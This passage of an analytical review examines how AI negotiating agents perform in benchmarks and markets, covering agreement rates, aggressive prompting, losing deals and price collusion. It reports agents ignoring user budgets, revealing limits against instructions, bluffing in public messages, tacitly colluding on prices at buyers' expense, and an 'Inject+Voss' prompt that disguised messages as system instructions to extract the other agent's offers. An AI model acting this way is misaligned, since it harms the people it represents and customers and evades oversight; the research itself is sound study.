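| Zhu and colleagues (PieArena) | Apparently | Yes | Only models that had walked away when no zone existed | 6 | Value of each side's alternative | 78.9–96.5% by model |
| Zhang and colleagues (TERMS-Bench) | No, two-thirds | Yes | Never go beyond the limit | 10 | Zero | 95.1–99.9%, and 52.2% for one model |

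The studies differ in too many ways for the table to show which rule matters most. PieArena has the fewest rounds and some of the lowest rates, but also the most complicated contracts. AgenticPay's sellers are instructed to close and cannot leave, which should favour agreement, yet its two small models have some of the worst results.

Failing to agree also has few consequences in all five studies. No factory shuts down for lack of parts, and no agent has to justify an impasse to its principal. More serious consequences could make agents more willing to concede, but could also lead them to exploit the other side's need for a deal. We can't tell from these agreement rates which effect would be larger.

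### Many runs of a few models

Liang and Xu's main test uses nine models, and the Yale tournament uses five. Running one model again with the same prompt is more like having one person repeat a negotiation with no memory of the last one than like recruiting a new person. Zhang and colleagues found that bargaining style differed much more between models than it did for one model facing different types of opponent.

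In TERMS-Bench, the 13 models' agreement rates average 95.0% where a zone of possible agreement existed. Without GPT-4o-mini, the average is 98.5%, so including that one model raises the average failure rate from 1.5% to 5.0%.

Together, the 13 models played 15,600 negotiations with a zone. If these were independent, the average would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.17 percentage points. But for estimating how AI models in general behave, the sample is 13 models, and the variation among them gives a standard error of about 3.6 points. An average of 37 independent negotiations would be equally uncertain. Even the larger figure probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats the models as a random sample when several come from the same companies.

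The large number of runs gives a precise impasse rate for one model on one task, which is useful to a firm that plans to use that model for similar work. The rate can't show how the next model will behave. If thousands of firms rent the same model, their agents may share its weaknesses, so their failures could come in clusters.

Testing a model against itself narrows the sample further, since both sides have the same habits. In AgenticPay's tasks with one buyer, one seller and one product, Llama-3.1-8B reached a deal with itself 46% of the time and Qwen3-14B 69% of the time. When Liu and colleagues paired different models, both rates rose to 87.5%. The self-play figures come from only 13 tasks, but the comparison suggests that a capable counterpart can help a weak agent reach a deal.

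The choice of model also appears to matter when agents represent real people. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent a Claude agent to trade it for one they would like. Anthropic then re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected the agents' negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

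### Why do the agents usually agree?

Model capability is the best-tested explanation for failures to agree. In Liang and Xu's study and in AgenticPay, almost all the failures came from the weaker models. Giving GPT-5.2 more or less time to reason changed how fast it reached a deal but not how often. It already reached a deal every time at the standard setting, so more reasoning couldn't have raised the rate.

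Liang and Xu also tested whether conversation helps agents reach agreement. When they repeated the main test with only numerical offers and no messages, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, which is about 78 impasses instead of 24 in the same number of runs. Messages prevent some failures, but the agents nearly always agree without them.

Wide bargaining zones probably help agents agree too, though there is less evidence for this. When the zone is wide, two agents can misjudge each other badly and still find a price both would accept. For an item advertised at $1,000 in the Yale study's second-hand listings, the sampling rule sets the seller's reservation price between $300 and $450 and the buyer's between $200 and $1,050. If the seller would take $375, buyers willing to pay at least that much would pay up to about $710 on average, which makes the average zone about $335 wide.

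Buyers with low reservation prices tend to face a narrower zone of possible agreement. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the weakest buyer, closed 90% of possible deals when its reservation price was in the top fifth and 80% when it was in the second-lowest fifth. o3's rate stayed between 97% and 99% throughout. Narrow zones may therefore be a problem mainly for weaker models. Liang and Xu's only test with a different resale price doubled it to $120, which widened the zone further.

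*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested a much narrower zone, about 4% of the price. The seller of a house would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated against themselves 100 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of people given the same task. The paper reports that people adapted to the situation and to their opponent, while the models anchored their offers at the extremes of the zone regardless of how strong their position was. If other models do the same, their high agreement rates are due more to wide zones than to skill at reading the other side.

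Another common explanation, though it can't be the only one, is that companies train language models to be agreeable. Bergemann and colleagues attribute some models' willingness to accept losses to this kind of training. But in TERMS-Bench, the models that nearly always agreed when there was a zone of possible agreement also refused almost every time there wasn't one. In the Yale tournament, the buyer that conceded fastest had the most impasses.

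Bergemann and colleagues showed that training can change agreement rates. They first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate transcripts of the model DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. This roughly doubled the small models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, then raised their agreement rates again but eroded the gains in surplus. The researchers attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a losing deal. The experiment tested training specifically for negotiation. Testing whether ordinary chatbot training makes agents agree more would require comparing the same model with and without it.

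The agents in these benchmarks also know exactly what each outcome is worth. A real principal may not know whether fast delivery is worth $100 or $300, and may not think to mention it. In Project Swap, an agent's ranking of ten books after a five-minute chat matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. Poor information seems to have led to disappointing swaps more than to deadlock. But people were giving these books away, so they had little reason to set a strict minimum.

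The explanation that matters most for delegation is that no principal in these five benchmarks chose a mandate. The researchers gave each agent its true reservation price, or the formula for calculating its profit, and let it accept anything better than no deal. The benchmarks therefore leave out the cause of failure that commitment theory describes, so their high agreement rates are not evidence against that theory.

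A benchmark could even miss such a failure. Suppose the van's seller authorised a minimum of $9,700 and the buyer a maximum of $9,300. A benchmark that used only those limits would show no price acceptable to both sides and would score the impasse as a correct refusal, even though the principals had lost $1,000.

Agents also don't always follow their instructions. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500. An agent that ignores its instructions can avoid an impasse at its user's expense. But in a tournament that Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. High agreement rates among agents given true limits and neutral instructions may therefore not carry over to agents told to hold out.

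## Do instructions to bargain hard cause breakdowns?

Instructions to bargain hard can cause breakdowns, at least when two agents have only each other to deal with. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) told pairs of AI agents to bargain either aggressively or fairly over the same resource. Two aggressive agents agreed in 31% of trials, compared with over 99% for two fair ones. But in the market among Anthropic's employees, where an agent could turn to another buyer or seller, aggressive instructions had no measurable effect on what people sold or at what price.

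Unlike the benchmarks, these studies compare agents instructed to bargain in different ways. None is designed to compare strict price limits with loose ones, so they mostly test the effect of a tough bargaining style, which is weaker than a commitment in Schelling's sense.

### Two aggressive agents

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, two agents divide the space on a shared road, one representing self-driving cars and the other cars with human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both agents claim a share for their side and send a message in support. If the claims add up to no more than the whole road, each side gets what it claimed. This is close to a repeated version of Nash's demand game. Neither agent can simply accept the other's proposal, so an agent may have to lower its own claim to reach a deal.

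Aggressive agents had instructions to get as much of the road as possible, even if that left less for the other side, while fair agents had instructions to look for a division that was fair to both. All the agents also had instructions to stay consistent with their identity and objective throughout. They all ran on Gemma3-12B, a Google model small enough to run on a laptop.

| Self-driving side | Human-driven side | Agreements in 270 trials | Agreement rate |
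| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 83 | 31% |
| Aggressive | Fair | 169 | 63% |
| Fair | Aggressive | 229 | 85% |
| Fair | Fair | 269 | 99.6% |

The agreement rate across all 1,080 trials was 69.4%, but that average means little because it depends on how many trials each pairing had. Comparing the rows is more useful. Zhou and colleagues assigned the objectives themselves and kept the model and rules the same, so the instructions caused the fall from nearly 100% to 31%.

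Making only one agent aggressive also caused failures, and more of them when that agent represented the self-driving cars. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this difference. The aggressive agent for the self-driving cars was instructed to take as much as possible even if this harmed the other side, while the prompt for the aggressive agent representing human-driven cars referred only to leaving the other side less road.

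In half of the trials, both agents also learned that human drivers react more slowly and need larger gaps, while self-driving cars can safely travel closer together. When an aggressive agent for self-driving cars faced a fair agent for human drivers, this information lowered the agreement rate from 70% to 55%. It may have given the fair agent reason to think that human drivers deserved more of the road. If so, a fair agent can become less flexible when it learns something that supports its own side. This explanation is speculative because the information made little difference in the other three pairings.

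These failures don't match commitment theory very well. A bargainer who has committed to a demand holds to it and waits for the other side to concede, but the demands of Zhou and colleagues' agents often moved further apart. In one failed negotiation, the two claims added up to 105% of the road in the first round, then 113%, 115%, 130% and finally 142%.

In all 330 failed trials, at least one agent raised its claim immediately after the other had criticised its position or pressed it to concede. This happened in only 20 of the 750 successful trials. Failed trials always lasted five rounds, so there were more chances for it to happen. Zhou and colleagues caution that the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

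When one agent pressed for a concession, the other lowered its claim in its reply 52% of the time in successful trials and 24% of the time in failed ones. Harsh language by itself didn't distinguish success from failure, since the agent under pressure pressed back about as often in successful trials (43% of the time) as in failed ones (42%).

The agents also wrote private notes that the other side couldn't see. Only 16 of 4,958 notes contained a threat, which Zhou and colleagues define as a plan to make things worse for the other side unless it gives way. But when a note expressed only an intention to make the other side concede, the public message was a threat 9% of the time, even though the agent hadn't planned one in its notes. This is weak evidence of bluffing, because a model's notes may not reflect what drives its decisions, but it gives no sign that the agents considered themselves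 bound by what they said.

The penalty for failing to agree on the road was fairly mild. Each extra round reduced the value of a deal by 10%. If the agents hadn't agreed after five rounds, each side received a share of the road proportional to its share of the traffic, at 66% of its first-round value. By the fifth round, a deal was therefore worth no more in total than a breakdown, and a side with 60% of the traffic would have lost by settling for 55% of the road. In the van sale, by contrast, the buyer and seller lose the whole $1,000 if they fail to agree, so a model that took this into account might concede sooner there than on the road.

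### A competition between prompts

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of instructions in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. In their competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI agents. Each agent met every other agent twice in each exercise. They bargained over the price of a table in the preliminary round, and over a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair in the final. The 451 agents, which ran on a small language model from 2024, took part in 180,098 negotiations. The results were published in the journal PNAS in 2026.

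A newer model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs) and for dominance (being assertive and pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts to check the scores.

Warm agents reached deals significantly more often than cold ones, in both the sales negotiations and the contract negotiations, which covered several issues. Dominant agents reached deals less often, but got more when they did. In the contract negotiations, warm agents earned fewer points per completed deal than cold ones but more points overall, because an impasse earned so little. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that warmth helps by preventing impasses rather than by securing better terms.

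Dominant agents claimed more value than submissive ones across all the sales, including those that ended in an impasse. A made-up example based on the van shows how this can happen. Suppose a submissive seller's agent completes 90 of 100 sales and gains $480 in each, while a dominant one completes 80 and gains $560. The dominant agent's principal earns $44,800 instead of $43,200, a gain of $1,600. But the buyers' total gain falls by $11,600, from $46,800 to $35,200, because they pay more in each sale and ten more sales fail.

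If the dominant agent completed only 75 sales, its principal would earn $42,000 and would do better with the submissive agent. The benefit of toughness therefore depends on how many deals it loses, and the most ruthless agents can lose too many. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and its impasse rate was so high that it had trouble claiming value.

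Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to put rapport first and act like a therapist instead of a negotiator, but also to use what it learned by listening to extract as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching agreements and claiming value, so an agent can evidently be selfish without driving others away. For example, the van's seller might get $9,600 by using an agent that asks friendly questions about why the buyer needs a van, but fail to sell it with one that opens with an ultimatum.

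Before every negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. An agent that does this can refuse bad deals without turning down good ones.

Prompts that relied on a trick could also do well. An agent called "Inject+Voss" disguised its messages as system instructions, asked the other agent to list its opening, middle and final offers, and assured it that nobody on the other side would see them. According to MIT Sloan, "Inject+Voss" was especially good at claiming value. An attack like this could prevent some impasses, since a buyer who learns the seller's true limit no longer has to guess what the seller will accept. But the buyer can then offer barely more than that limit and keep nearly all of the surplus.

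The competition's results warrant caution because participants wrote their own prompts, so warmth may have come with other qualities. For example, a person who thinks to write a considerate prompt may also write a clearer one. Zhou and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by assigning the instructions, but it tested far fewer of them.

The warm agents' lower average per completed deal also doesn't prove that they conceded more, because their extra deals may often have been ones with little to gain. Suppose two agents each gain $500 per sale in nine easy sales, and only the warm one completes a tenth, with just $100 to gain. The warm agent's average falls to $460, even though it got the same price as the other agent in every sale they both completed.

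The transcripts also leave open whether an agent's language causes impasses or only reflects its unwillingness to compromise. Vaccaro and colleagues found that questions, gratitude and positive language were associated with agreement, and long conversations with impasse. They suggest that dominant agents talked for longer because they were less willing to compromise. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that agents could keep up verbal pressure and still agree as long as they lowered their claims. If inflexibility is the cause, adding polite phrases to a prompt would prevent few impasses unless it also made the agent more flexible.

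With 180,098 negotiations, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Only 451 prompts produced all of them, so the evidence about prompting is much thinner than the total suggests. The agents' model was also weak by current standards, and weaker models caused most of the failures in several benchmarks. Newer models might handle an aggressive opponent better, but they might also follow an instruction to be ruthless more effectively.

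### A market with other partners

Project Deal, Anthropic's week-long market among 69 employees, points the other way. In interviews beforehand, participants told Claude their minimum prices and how they wanted their agent to behave. One wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", and another told his agent to bargain hard and start with a low offer. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify those who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

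Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once with the same people and goods, though employees exchanged real items in only one. In two versions, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares the estimated effects of aggressive instructions and of using the stronger model. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

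| Outcome | Aggressive instructions | Opus instead of Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) |
| Price a seller gets | About +$1 (p = 0.28) | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) |
| Price a buyer pays | +$0.56 (p = 0.78) | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) |

Aggressive sellers sold their goods for about $6 more than others, but they had also told Claude to ask for about $26 more. Accounting for their asking and minimum prices reduces this difference to the $1 shown in the table. The median price was $12, so the $2 or $3 that came from using a better model was meaningful.

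People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. That is a large difference, because the 69 people made 186 deals, or about five each, counting both purchases and sales. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Anthropic concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence for the model's effect is good, but the evidence that instructions don't matter is weak. Given the p-value of 0.43, aggression could plausibly have lowered an item's chance of selling by as much as 8 percentage points or raised it by as much as 18. By the same reasoning, aggressive buyers could have paid anywhere from about $3 less to $4 more than others. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having the better model.

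The difference in precision comes partly from the design. Anthropic assigned the models at random, and many people had both, so it could compare how the same person's goods sold with each model. But people chose their own instructions and kept them in all four versions, so Anthropic could look for any effect of aggression only by comparing different people with different things to sell.

Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's demographics and the way they write prompts affect how well their agents perform. If people who want aggressive agents also differ in how well they describe what they want, the effects of the two are hard to separate in a market like Project Deal.

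Anthropic's book market, Project Swap, addressed this problem more directly, because Anthropic varied the instructions itself instead of relying on what each participant asked for. The instructions mattered less than the choice of model. Still, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, agents told to be tough and merciless did slightly better than others.

Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their owners had ranked lower so that every agent in the market could bring a book home. This prevented failures, but their owners might have preferred a better book. The ruthless agents' small advantage may therefore have depended on having generous partners, as a hard bargainer's does in the van game.

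### Why the results differ

Access to other partners probably explains some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues' agents had no one else to bargain with, and a failed negotiation in the MIT competition was final. In an open market, a seller who loses one buyer can sell to the next. Suppose an aggressive agent fails in 30% of its negotiations and a mild one in 10%. With one interested buyer, the aggressive agent sells the item 70% of the time and the mild one 90%. With three interested buyers, the figures rise to 97% and 99.9%, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 3.

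So the share of goods that sell is a poor measure of impasses. In Project Deal, negotiations among aggressive agents could have broken down much more often without changing the results, as long as somebody else eventually bought the goods. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of the goods went unsold and so can't have had other willing buyers waiting.

Having other possible partners can also make an impasse more likely in each negotiation, because a party loses less by walking away. If the van's buyer can find a similar van for $9,600, a seller's agent that demands $9,700 loses the sale. But less surplus disappears, because the buyer loses only the difference between $9,600 and whatever lower price the two could have agreed on.

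Telling an agent how to talk is also different from telling it what to refuse. An agent told to bargain hard can still make a late concession, unless that would break a strict floor. In Project Deal, the employees gave their minimum prices separately from their wishes about style, so their agents could bargain aggressively within a range the employees would accept.

This is also consistent with the Yale tournament, where the seller that opened highest had the best agreement rate, and with Liang and Xu's finding that prompting agents to be patient changed how the surplus was divided. Instructions can affect who gets more without preventing a deal, if the agent remains willing to make concessions.

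But negotiations can break down even without a strict limit. Zhou and colleagues' aggressive agents had no minimum share. They were told to get as much as possible and to stay consistent with that goal. A small model might interpret conceding as a failure to follow its instructions, even when a deal would serve its side better. A principal who writes "get the highest price you can" probably prefers a sale at a moderate price to no sale, but nothing in that instruction makes this clear to the agent.

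The other likely reason for the conflict is how far a model follows such instructions. Anthropic doubts that its agents ignored what people asked for. When an employee called Rowan told his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, it did so throughout the market. But a model can adopt a voice and still make decisions in its usual way. Rowan's agent offered $55 for a bike and agreed at once when the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65. An agent with a reputation for ruthlessness might have refused, and the result would then have depended on how the seller responded.

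Anthropic's agents all ran on versions of Claude, which may share a tendency to settle. This tendency appeared in the book traders that accepted worse books for the sake of the group. Gemma3-12B seems much easier to push into conflict, at least with the prompts that Zhou and colleagues used. To separate these explanations, a study would have to give the same instructions to bargain hard to a range of models, in both a closed pair and an open market. No study has yet done this.

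### Would principals choose hard agents?

Aggressive instructions matter less if few people would give them. The results above suggest that the best instructions depend on whom the agent will bargain with.

Combining the van sale with the agreement rates from the road experiment gives a rough estimate of what each side gains by sending a hard or a soft agent. Two soft agents agree 99.6% of the time, two hard ones 31%, and a mixed pair 74%, averaged over the two mixed pairings. Suppose that a hard agent gets $700 of the $1,000 surplus when it makes a deal with a soft one, and that two agents of the same type split the surplus evenly when they make a deal. Each side's average gain is then as follows.

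| | Other side is soft | Other side is hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own agent is soft | $498 | $221 |
| Own agent is hard | $516 | $154 |

A hard agent earns its principal $18 more than a soft agent would against a soft opponent, and $67 less against a hard one. Hard and soft agents do equally well when 21% of agents are hard, and about 12% of negotiations then fail. In the hard/soft game with the same demand of $700, 40% of bargainers are hard and 16% of negotiations fail. The results differ because soft bargainers in that game always give way, whereas fair agents and aggressive ones failed to agree in a quarter of the road trials.

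The advantage of sending a hard agent could also easily disappear. If the agent earned less than about $676 against a soft one, nobody would gain by sending it, whatever the other side did. These numbers come from one small model and a task in which a breakdown still paid something, so they don't indicate how many people would choose hard agents for a real sale. They do show that hard bargaining is less worthwhile when it sometimes fails against flexible opponents as well as stubborn ones.

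The prompt that wins a competition may not be one that would last. In a round robin, an agent's score is an average over all the prompts that people happened to submit, so a dominant prompt that does well against accommodating agents could do badly once other people copy it. In the example above, if 60% of agents were hard, a hard agent would average $299 and a soft one $332. To find out which prompts would last, researchers would have to let people revise them repeatedly in response to what others had chosen.

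The MIT competition also gave participants reasons to be considerate that an ordinary seller may not have. Vaccaro and colleagues judged agents on the value they claimed, the value they created for both sides, the impression they left on the other side and how quickly they finished. Someone selling a van to a stranger cares mainly about the price. A firm that buys from the same suppliers every month is in a position more like the participants', because a supplier may refuse to negotiate with it again after an unpleasant negotiation.

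Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says many people believe they may as well be ruthless with a bot because it has endless patience. People who believe this would choose more aggressive agents against a bot than against a human. In the earlier experiments with human delegates, principals chose negotiators who were so aggressive that they hurt the principals' own interests. People who had just faced a tough software agent also became more willing to authorise deceptive tactics. Project Deal's participants asked for both aggressive and friendly agents, but they were trading with colleagues, and at least one gave that as his reason for wanting a friendly agent.

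The companies that build the models will also decide some of this. According to 凤凰网's summary, Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers pursue their clients' interests while keeping an outcome fair, and is working on norms for how its models should negotiate with each other, including how suspicious an agent should be of its counterpart. If a supplier refuses to let its agents be ruthless, its users could switch to one that allows it.

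Experience may not correct a poor choice. In Project Deal, 28 people had the weaker model in one of the mixed markets and the stronger one in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people can't tell that they have a worse agent when they see both sets of results, they are unlikely to notice that an agent missed a deal. A seller whose hard-bargaining agent gets $9,700 for the van sees a good price. If the agent loses a buyer who would have paid $9,600, the seller sees only that there was no sale, and may assume that the buyer was never serious.

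## Do AI agents accept deals they should refuse, or collude?

AI agents sometimes accept deals that leave their principals worse off than no deal, though newer models rarely do so when they have a clear price limit. Agents that set prices for competing sellers have also kept those prices high in many simulated markets, at the buyers' expense. There is almost no evidence so far that two agents negotiating with each other collude at the expense of both people they represent. A high agreement rate doesn't rule out any of these problems.

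### Deals worse than no deal

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buyers' agents a budget and sellers' agents a wholesale cost, and told them to reject any price above the budget or below the cost. Nine models bargained with each other and with themselves over the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with GPT-4o.

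The buyer negotiated for each product under five budgets: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, halfway between retail and cost, the cost itself, and 80% of the cost. At the lowest budget, no price suits both sides, so every deal breaks at least one side's limit. The table shows the share of all negotiations in which each model broke its own limit.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
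| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Low budgets caused most of the bad deals. No buyer's agent overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. But when the budget was below the seller's cost, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of negotiations. Even o4-mini sometimes sold below cost at this budget, though it never did at higher ones. Stanford HAI described a case from these experiments in which an agent with a $500 budget paid $900 for an iPhone.

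Large budgets led some buyers' agents to pay more than the retail price. In a sample of the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues read, this often happened after the seller's agent asked for the budget early on. Many buyers' agents revealed their budget, although their instructions discouraged it, and the seller's agent then raised its price towards that figure. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models never overpaid in this way.

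These agents treated a budget as if it were a reservation price. Someone with $32,000 to spend on a car that any dealer sells for $27,000 should pay no more than $27,000. An agent that pays $29,000 stays within the budget but leaves its principal $2,000 worse off than if it had walked away and bought from another dealer.

Agents also won smaller discounts when they had more to spend, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agents stop bargaining once a price falls within the budget. But part of the gap arises because a buyer on a tight budget can't accept a small discount, which would leave the price above the budget.

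Weaker agents got worse terms even when they kept to their limits. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which every pairing they studied had made a deal. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid 1.1–2.1% more than another copy of DeepSeek-R1 did, and weaker sellers received 6.9–14.1% less. These percentages are differences in average price, and sellers' profit falls by much more than the "up to 14%" that Stanford HAI describes. For example, a Toyota Camry in the dataset retails for $26,995 and costs the seller an estimated $21,596. The seller would make $3,750 at a 6.11% discount, the average between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, but $715 at a 17.35% discount, the average when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

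An agreement rate counts both of those sales as successes. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B closed more sales than average at every budget level, including the one where they should have closed none. Yet GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. Newer models show a milder version of the same problem. In TERMS-Bench, where models bargained with a fixed program, Zhang and colleagues found that Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of worthwhile deals but captured only 52% of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and captured 69%.

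Agents may also follow a stated limit more reliably than one they have to calculate. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini never made a bad deal when it was given a reservation price and no bargaining zone existed. In a commercial version, its profit depended on the resale value, the cost of fulfilling the order, overheads and the size of the lot, and 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. The older models that Liang and Xu tested also had to work out their own limits, and they signed losing contracts more often than they reached an impasse.

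A skilled opponent can push an agent past even a stated limit. The Yale tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues included 200 listings with no price that suited both sides. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%. Their averages against all five buyers were 2.3% and 1.9%, which means that neither sold at a loss to any buyer except o3, and a test against only the other four would have missed the problem.

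### Delegates who settle at their principals' expense

When o3 talks GPT-4.1 into a losing sale, one principal loses and the other gains. Delegates who collude against both principals must leave both worse off, and they can't do that just by choosing a price within the bargaining zone, because a price that is worse for one side is better for the other.

Delegates can collude by closing a deal that both principals should refuse. Suppose the van's buyer would pay at most $8,500 and the seller needs at least $9,000. If their delegates agree on $8,750, each principal loses $250, but human delegates who each earn $50 for any sale would both gain. Delegates could also finish sooner by leaving worthwhile terms, such as the van's delivery, out of the contract, which wastes surplus the principals could have shared.

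An AI agent earns no fee for closing a deal, but its instructions or training can still make closing its aim, as reinforcement learning did with Bergemann and colleagues' small models. If both sides' agents have this aim, neither has to persuade the other to put closing first. Running both on the same model could make collusion easier, since each would tend to respond to an offer as the other would. The principals would also have to not notice, which is easy if they see only the final price and not the messages.

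It would be more worrying if agents deliberately hid their coordination. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine covert coordination that evades monitoring, among other failures. They use words such as "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying that the agents intend it. By that definition, two agents that both tend to close deals could collude without exchanging secret messages.

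No published experiment appears to have tested whether two delegates will sacrifice both principals' interests to reach a deal. The Yale tournament offers a little indirect evidence that they won't. When o3 bargained with a copy of itself over the 200 listings with no bargaining zone, the seller never accepted a loss. If sharing a model made agents eager to settle at any price, some losses should have appeared. But zero losses in 200 listings is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%, and o3 is only one model.

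Anthropic's book market is slight evidence to the contrary, since some agents there accepted worse books for the sake of the group. Nobody lost money, though, and other owners benefited.

### How sellers can collude without talking

In a cartel, sellers who would normally undercut each other all keep their prices high, so a buyer who refuses a high price can't get a lower one from a competitor. A single sale between one buyer and one seller can't be a cartel. A higher price in that sale moves money from the buyer to the seller, but the buyer can refuse it and go to a competitor.

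Suppose two dealers sell identical vans that cost them $9,000 each. Every week, one buyer who will pay up to $10,000 buys from the cheaper dealer, or picks one at random if the prices are the same. Each dealer can ask either $9,800 or $9,450. The table shows a dealer's average weekly gain.

| | Other dealer asks $9,800 | Other dealer asks $9,450 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dealer asks $9,800 | $400 | $0 |
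| Dealer asks $9,450 | $450 | $225 |

If the dealers met only once, each would earn more by asking $9,450, whatever the other did. But they meet every week. Both start by asking $9,800, and each earns $400 a week. A dealer who cuts the price to $9,450 earns $450 that week, but the other sees the cut and asks $9,450 from then on, so each earns $225 a week. The first dealer gains $50 once and then loses $175 every week. The threat of retaliation therefore keeps prices high without any agreement or conversation, which economists call tacit collusion.

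The threat works only on dealers who care about later weeks. With two dealers, a dollar next week must be worth at least 22 cents today to each dealer. With five, it must be worth at least 81 cents, because each earns only $160 a week at the high price and can still earn $450 by undercutting. Each dealer must also be able to see when another cuts the price.

### Language models as sellers

Researchers first found this behaviour in much simpler software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which two algorithms using Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, came to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. These algorithms needed long training, which made them hard to use in practice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that this limitation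 led Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) to ask whether language models, which don't need such training, would collude too. In their experiments, agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices when told only to maximise long-run profit. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this result holds when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1 and made agents patient or impatient by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit.

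| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One agent and one Q-learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

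Most of this fits the van dealers' arithmetic, in which impatience, poor information and extra competitors all make undercutting more attractive. But prices rose when a third seller joined, which doesn't fit. The two models of different sizes also kept prices high, apparently because the larger one set the price and the smaller one followed.

Lee put four sellers in each market and tested a cheap model from each of four companies, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is a perfect cartel's profit, four Claude agents reached 79%, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. The Claude agents' average price was more than 40% above the competitive level, so having four sellers doesn't necessarily keep prices down. Four GPT agents earned less than the competitive profit. In most of their markets, prices drifted so high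 that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both buyers and sellers.

Mixing models didn't reliably help either. Two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 92%, more than either model did alone. Markets with one agent from each company averaged 2%, compared with 40% across the four single-model markets. Lee treats this difference as significant, but the p-value rises from 0.017 to 0.12 when corrected for the seven mixtures tested.

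How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets for identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and competition should be strongest. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every period kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated the range their prices were drawn from, moved towards the competitive price. The two setups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature kept prices high.

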